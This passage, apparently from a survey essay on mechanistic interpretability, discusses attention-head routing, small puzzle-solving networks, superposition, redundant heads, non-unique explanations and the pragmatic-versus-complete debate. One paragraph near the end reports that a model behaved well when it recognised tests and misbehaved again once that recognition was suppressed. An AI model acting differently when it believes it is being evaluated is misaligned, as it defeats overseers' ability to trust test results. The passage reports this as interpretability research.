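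In the Aunt Sally example, one important feature on the earlier token represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed it only in the QK circuits of the relevant heads, the model began to suggest generic names for aunts. In a multiple-choice question, a feature for "correct answer" helped direct attention to the chosen option, and moving it to another option changed the answer. In the line-break study, the same method paired a feature for the current count with one for the width of the previous line, which led the team to the boundary heads.

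This addresses the routing question directly but only partly. A score of 5 at one token explains little if another token scores 6, and the method doesn't automatically find the features that keep scores low at other tokens. It also explains only one prompt at a time.

Other methods look for small sets of directions instead of dictionary features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that components write at one token and that determine where heads attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts and calculates how much each contributes to an attention score. It also gives the share these parts leave unexplained, which would be useful to know for the Sudoku heads.

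### The same heads on other text

An explanation based on one task can describe an attention head accurately and still miss most of what the head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of text to re-examine a head that helps compute line width. They found that the head also links the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the two tokens of a year such as 1776.

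When Luger and colleagues tested every year from 1000 to 1999, the head responded strongly only up to 1986. The attributions for individual years had not revealed this limit and had seemed to apply to the whole range.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers also has a broader role, as none of its strongest examples involved multiple choice. It seems to find the earlier content that the model is about to repeat, but Luger and colleagues couldn't describe this role precisely enough to test it on every example.

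A third head was even harder to explain. In 98 per cent of 185 sentences listing cities said to be in one country, it attended more to the single foreign city than to any of the other cities. In ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia at that "a", and the third head responded to them. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Even knowing this, Luger and colleagues could not explain many of the head's other examples, some of which had nothing to do with places.

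## What the cases share and why complete accounts are rare

The five questions get very uneven answers across the eleven best-studied cases:

| Task | Facts encoded | Why heads attend | Choice of answer | Joins tested | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last even number before "+" | Tokens and positions | Known | Mapped, neurons unexplained | No | Typical sequences |
| Sudoku | Digits present in each row, column and box | Unknown | Known for naked singles | No | One kind of move |
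| Modular addition | Points on circles | Traced to the embedding | Waves that peak at the answer | Yes | All questions, 433 of 512 neurons |
| 2-SAT | Clauses | Not explained | Neurons test assignments | Yes | Test formulas |
| Path through a tree | Edges, goal, partial paths | Known in two layers of six | Partly known | Yes | Short paths |
| Path through a maze | Open passages | Known in the first layer | Unknown | Yes, as far as the map | The map |
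| Othello | Owner of each disc | Known for a few heads | Partly known | Some | Under half of one layer's neurons |
| Digit extraction | Textbook steps, not passed on | Not studied | Unknown | Yes, at one token | Routes only |
| Rules and facts in Gemma-2-9B | Directions not identified | Partly known | Heads copy a letter | Some | First letter of the proof |
| Closing quotation mark | Presence and type of opening mark | Traced to two neurons | One head copies the type | Some | The task's own examples |
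| Line breaks | Counts along curves | Known for the main heads | Partly known | Some | Mostly one prompt |

Representation is the best-covered stage, and routing is the one most often missing. Only the studies of the "+" rule, modular addition and the quotation mark explain the attention that their whole task depends on. In all three, the keys come from the embedding or from neurons that read it directly. The tree and maze studies also traced attention back to the weights, but only in the first layer or two. In later layers, queries and keys depend on the outputs of several earlier components, and most accounts describe attention without explaining it. The line-break study is the main exception.

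Depth therefore seems to matter more than the number of parameters. The tasks with fuller accounts also need only one procedure. The same trigonometry answers every question in modular addition, whereas a Sudoku solver needs naked singles, hidden singles, guesses and a way to recover from wrong ones. It helped too that an experimenter can run all 12,769 additions, but only a tiny sample of Othello games. Some of this pattern is probably due to selection, though. Researchers choose tasks they expect to be able to explain, as Gao and colleagues did when they picked three of their 20 tasks.

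### What "end to end" has meant

Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku account is end to end in that it explains something at every stage. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, use "end to end" for an account that is strong where the Sudoku account is weak.

The transformer has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, with two layers each. The prompt defines which letters stand for which colours and gives an example of a function. Suppose A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". S therefore outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. The network should answer "A S B" with "blue red blue".

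It does this by passing positions between tokens. In the example, the first "pink" receives the position of its letter, D, which is third in "B S D". In the definition of B, "blue" receives the position of B in the question, which is also third. When the decoder writes its first colour, one head reads "third" from the example, and another finds the colour labelled "third", which is blue, and copies it. The heads attend where they do because the query and the key contain the same named fact.

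However, Tang and colleagues analysed only attention heads, because earlier work had found MLPs less relevant to similar tasks. One step may need MLPs. To determine that D is third in "B S D", the network has to compare the positions of D and S. Two heads fetch these positions, and Tang and colleagues suggest that a later head takes the difference, but an MLP neuron could also do this.

They tested the account by swapping the position labels of the two arguments. As predicted, the output head moved its attention to the wrong colour, and random shuffles had no such effect. But accuracy fell only from 94 to 76 per cent even though the main circuit was pointing to the wrong colour, so this circuit can't be the whole explanation.

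A third way to get a complete account is to train a network so small that there is little to explain. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer, two heads and no MLP. The model reads two names and a repeat of one of them, and has to give the other, so after John, Mary, John, the answer is Mary. With six names there are only 60 sequences. According to Adhikari's 2025 preprint, the model was trained on all 60 and gets them all right.

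One head writes roughly the sum of the two names, and the other roughly the right name minus the wrong one. The wrong name cancels:

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

Even here the routing isn't settled. Adhikari concludes from averaged attention maps that the second head attends to the repeated name and to whichever earlier name differs from it. A single layer can't make that comparison, because each name's attention score depends only on the name and its position. The ratio between the weights on the first two names is therefore the same whichever of them is repeated. The averages can still differ, because softmax divides the weight differently when a high-scoring name appears twice. A simpler mechanism would also work, in which one head adds both names and the other subtracts the name in third place.

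Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. Adhikari attributes its success to interactions between queries and values in the preprint's abstract, but to queries and keys in the published one. In the preprint's ablations, keys mattered least. A reader can therefore dispute the routing even in a network with an eight-dimensional residual stream, which makes it less surprising that the Sudoku account omits routing.

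### Missing experiments

Some gaps arise simply because each stage has its own tool, and a study can end with a convincing result from one tool without connecting it to the next stage.

In the Sudoku network, for example, Kniazev and Fijalkow tested the presence directions across layers by copying in the components for the target cell's row, column and box from the board one move later, when all three contained the digit. The logit of the original move dropped sharply, so something later in the network is sensitive to these directions. The experiment measured only the final logits, so it doesn't show whether the naked-single neurons are sensitive to them. Recording those neurons during the same runs would have tested this directly. The code, the data and a trained model are public, so anyone can still do it.

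The tree and maze teams used ordinary tools to test how the parts of their explanations connect, which suggests that more of this work is feasible now. But a lack of such tests can't explain why careful attempts on Othello or digit extraction still left large gaps.

### Features that share neurons

A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A two-dimensional plane, for example, can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neurons that set negative values to zero turn these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two features are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the neurons still identify the right features, but at half strength.

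This is efficient for the network but makes it harder to study. Deleting the first direction also removes a quarter of the second feature's reading, so an ablation never affects only one feature. A unit that responds to several features also has no single description.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, lists superposition among the main obstacles to reverse engineering, especially when features are spread across layers. The team also reports that learned dictionaries, the usual remedy, leave a sizeable error that "shows no signs of going away".

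The small puzzle solvers only partly support this explanation. The 91 naked-single neurons each serve one cell, and most neurons in the modular-addition network work at one frequency, so the gaps in those accounts are elsewhere. The evidence is stronger for networks that do many things. The much smaller circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models suggest that ordinary training spreads a computation over far more parts than it needs. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the largest models.

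### Spare parts

If two heads carry the same fact and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing. An experimenter who tests one head at a time will therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Tang and colleagues found redundancy of this kind throughout their network. No single head was essential to its performance, and swapping the labels probably did so little damage because two other heads also write colours to the output. When the researchers removed the head that reads the example, along with two similar heads, the position information it supplied disappeared from the output head's queries.

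Testing groups of heads works if the experimenter knows which heads belong together. Otherwise, the number of groups to test grows quickly with group size. The Sudoku network's 64 heads form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. Removing one head from that network has modest effects, which would fit redundancy, although nobody has tested groups there.

A network can also compensate more actively, when later components change their behaviour after an earlier one is removed. Google DeepMind calls this self-repair and says it prevents researchers from getting clean information from interventions. It may be less of a problem at the end of a network. Removing a naked-single neuron from the Sudoku network had a clear effect because no later head or neuron could compensate.

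Researchers can also keep a few components running and hold the rest fixed, as the study of Gemma-2-9B did with 13 heads. Backup heads can't interfere with such a test, but it shows only that the chosen heads are enough to produce the behaviour. The intact network may also use others. Tang and colleagues explicitly looked for a minimal sufficient circuit, removing heads until each remaining one had a distinct role. The resulting circuit is easier to understand, partly because it leaves out redundancy.

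### Many explanations for one network

An explanation with a perfect score may still not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons in each circuit and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

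To see how one neuron can support two interpretations, take a neuron that adds its inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | "On" above 0.5 | "On" above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | on | on |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one, and its activations give no reason to choose one threshold over the other.

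Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for parts of the network that behave like its intermediate steps when intervened on. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Each fitted the network perfectly, and the two had 159 perfect fits in total.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. A network trained to recognise two handwritten digits had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

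These totals exaggerate the difficulty for richer tasks. XOR has four possible inputs and a one-bit answer, so there are few ways to expose a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four gates. Modular addition has 113 possible answers and thousands of possible inputs, which rule out far more wrong explanations. Even so, the clock and pizza algorithms show that rival explanations can survive until someone tests the intermediate steps.

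Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. For anyone who wants the actual mechanism, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify leaving a component out. So non-uniqueness makes incomplete accounts hard to trust, because someone could build a rival account from whatever they leave out, but it doesn't directly explain why complete accounts are rare.

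### Heads that make no sense alone

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why routing in particular might be hard to explain. The paper studies two-layer transformers on nested brackets, the same kind of task that Sharma and colleagues used. Earlier researchers had found heads that attend to the bracket that must be closed next, as one would expect.

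Wen and colleagues prove that the network doesn't need this pattern. In the sequence "( [ ]", the square brackets are already matched and should no longer affect the prediction. If the head's contributions from "[" and "]" cancel, only the contribution from "(" remains, even when the head attends equally to all three. A network can therefore solve the task with almost any attention pattern, as long as matched pairs cancel. This holds even though the proof assumes that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth.

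This also happens in practice. The trained networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, but their attention maps typically didn't show the expected pattern. How well finished pairs cancelled was a better guide, because networks with better cancellation tended to generalise better. Penalising poor cancellation during training helped the networks handle longer sequences.

The attention maps alone would not reveal an algorithm in these networks, because the regularity lies in how queries, keys and values work together. A second theorem shows that any transformer can be approximated by deleting parts of a larger random one, so a weight matrix examined by itself may also reveal little about what the whole network computes.

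In Sharma and colleagues' networks, however, attention to the matching bracket was essential for distant pairs. Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict attempts to explain a whole circuit. They question inferring an algorithm from one component, which is how many studies of attention begin. Of the explanations for why complete accounts are rare, this one best fits the pattern in the routing column.

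### The price of the last few per cent

The first part of an explanation often takes the least work, because researchers start with the most common and regular behaviour. In Sudoku, that was the naked single. Each of the other kinds of move will need its own explanation, which will cover fewer cases.

Even very small networks can be hard to explain completely. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it seriously tried to understand has 432, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the Sudoku transformer, and ARC did not succeed.

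Both of these are recurrent networks, though the collection also includes transformers. They read a list one number at a time, updating a small set of neurons, and have to find the position of the second-largest number. In ARC's view, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy by deduction from the weights, without running it on examples.

To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC counts surprise in bits. Checking something that could equally have gone either way costs one bit. For a ten-parameter network trained on the same task, with two neurons and a list of two numbers, the bill is:

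- 14 bits to check the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four
- 4 bits to compare pairs of coefficients
- 22 bits to confirm that two other pairs are equal to within one part in 2,048

The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training had to get right, so ARC counts this network as fully understood. The deduction also predicts the network's error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

This method works through the network's behaviour region by region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for meaningful neurons instead. Five of the network's 16 neurons have a clear role. One holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the remaining 11 are more densely connected, and ARC hasn't worked out how they fit together.

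The team nevertheless extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 neurons, which gets 99 per cent of lists right, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained network. Someone can therefore build a good algorithm for a task by hand and still not know how a slightly less accurate trained network does the same task.

ARC's standard is far stricter than the one behind most accounts in this field, and ARC doesn't think the field is close to meeting it. How rare complete accounts are depends partly on the standard used. But the steep rise in effort doesn't depend on ARC's way of counting, because the unexplained neurons would be a gap under any of the five questions.

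### Is completeness worth the effort?

The team at Google DeepMind has largely stopped trying to produce complete accounts. It describes this as a move away from "complete reverse-engineering" and towards problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe. Its leader, Neel Nanda, has first-hand experience of such work, since he also led the modular-addition study, the fullest account among the eleven cases.

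One reason is the team's disappointment with its own and other people's results. Another is that existing methods struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and tool use. But the team's main argument is that useful work doesn't require a complete account of a model. Its leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had apparently stopped misbehaving but had become good at recognising tests. Although they understood very little of the rest of the model, Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with that recognition by comparing a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the model started misbehaving again, at a rate of about 8 per cent.

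The team also worries about research that never meets a clear test. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations, and now thinks it learned little from this measure. It learned more from practical tasks, such as checking whether classifiers built on the autoencoders worked better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly didn't. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, therefore argues for tying research to tasks with an objective result. He took a similar view in a July 2025 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, saying that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should be enough, provided that other safety techniques cover what is missed.

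ARC draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same record. It thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should first be able to explain networks with a few hundred parameters. If that proves impossible, the field will at least know how hard the problem is. Bau Lab also encourages work at this scale. Its *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small trained networks for anyone to reverse-engineer, on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence.

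A pragmatist can reply that the argument persuades only people who already want the complete explanation. Google DeepMind regards ambitious work as one bet among several. It can't rule out that such work will succeed with time, but wants to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks. The team responds to the complaint that these tasks are too narrow to measure understanding by arguing that a task can test understanding itself. For instance, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it.

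ARC's challenge partly meets the demand for a clear test. The goal is a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Success can be measured, so nobody has to rely on a feeling of insight. The task is still far from the problems that Google DeepMind wants to solve.

The cases support the pragmatic view that an incomplete account can be enough to predict a model's behavior. Gao and colleagues, for example, could predict the full model's failures from a partial account of how it counts brackets. A partial account is much weaker evidence that a network will never do something, because the unexplained part might produce that behavior. ARC is interested in estimating the probability of very rare events, which would help here because sampling is unlikely to find an event that occurs once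 in a billion runs.

However, ARC's preferred approach may not produce an explanation in the ordinary sense. ARC wants algorithms that produce these estimates automatically, and such an algorithm could fully account for a network's accuracy without giving a person any steps to follow. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".
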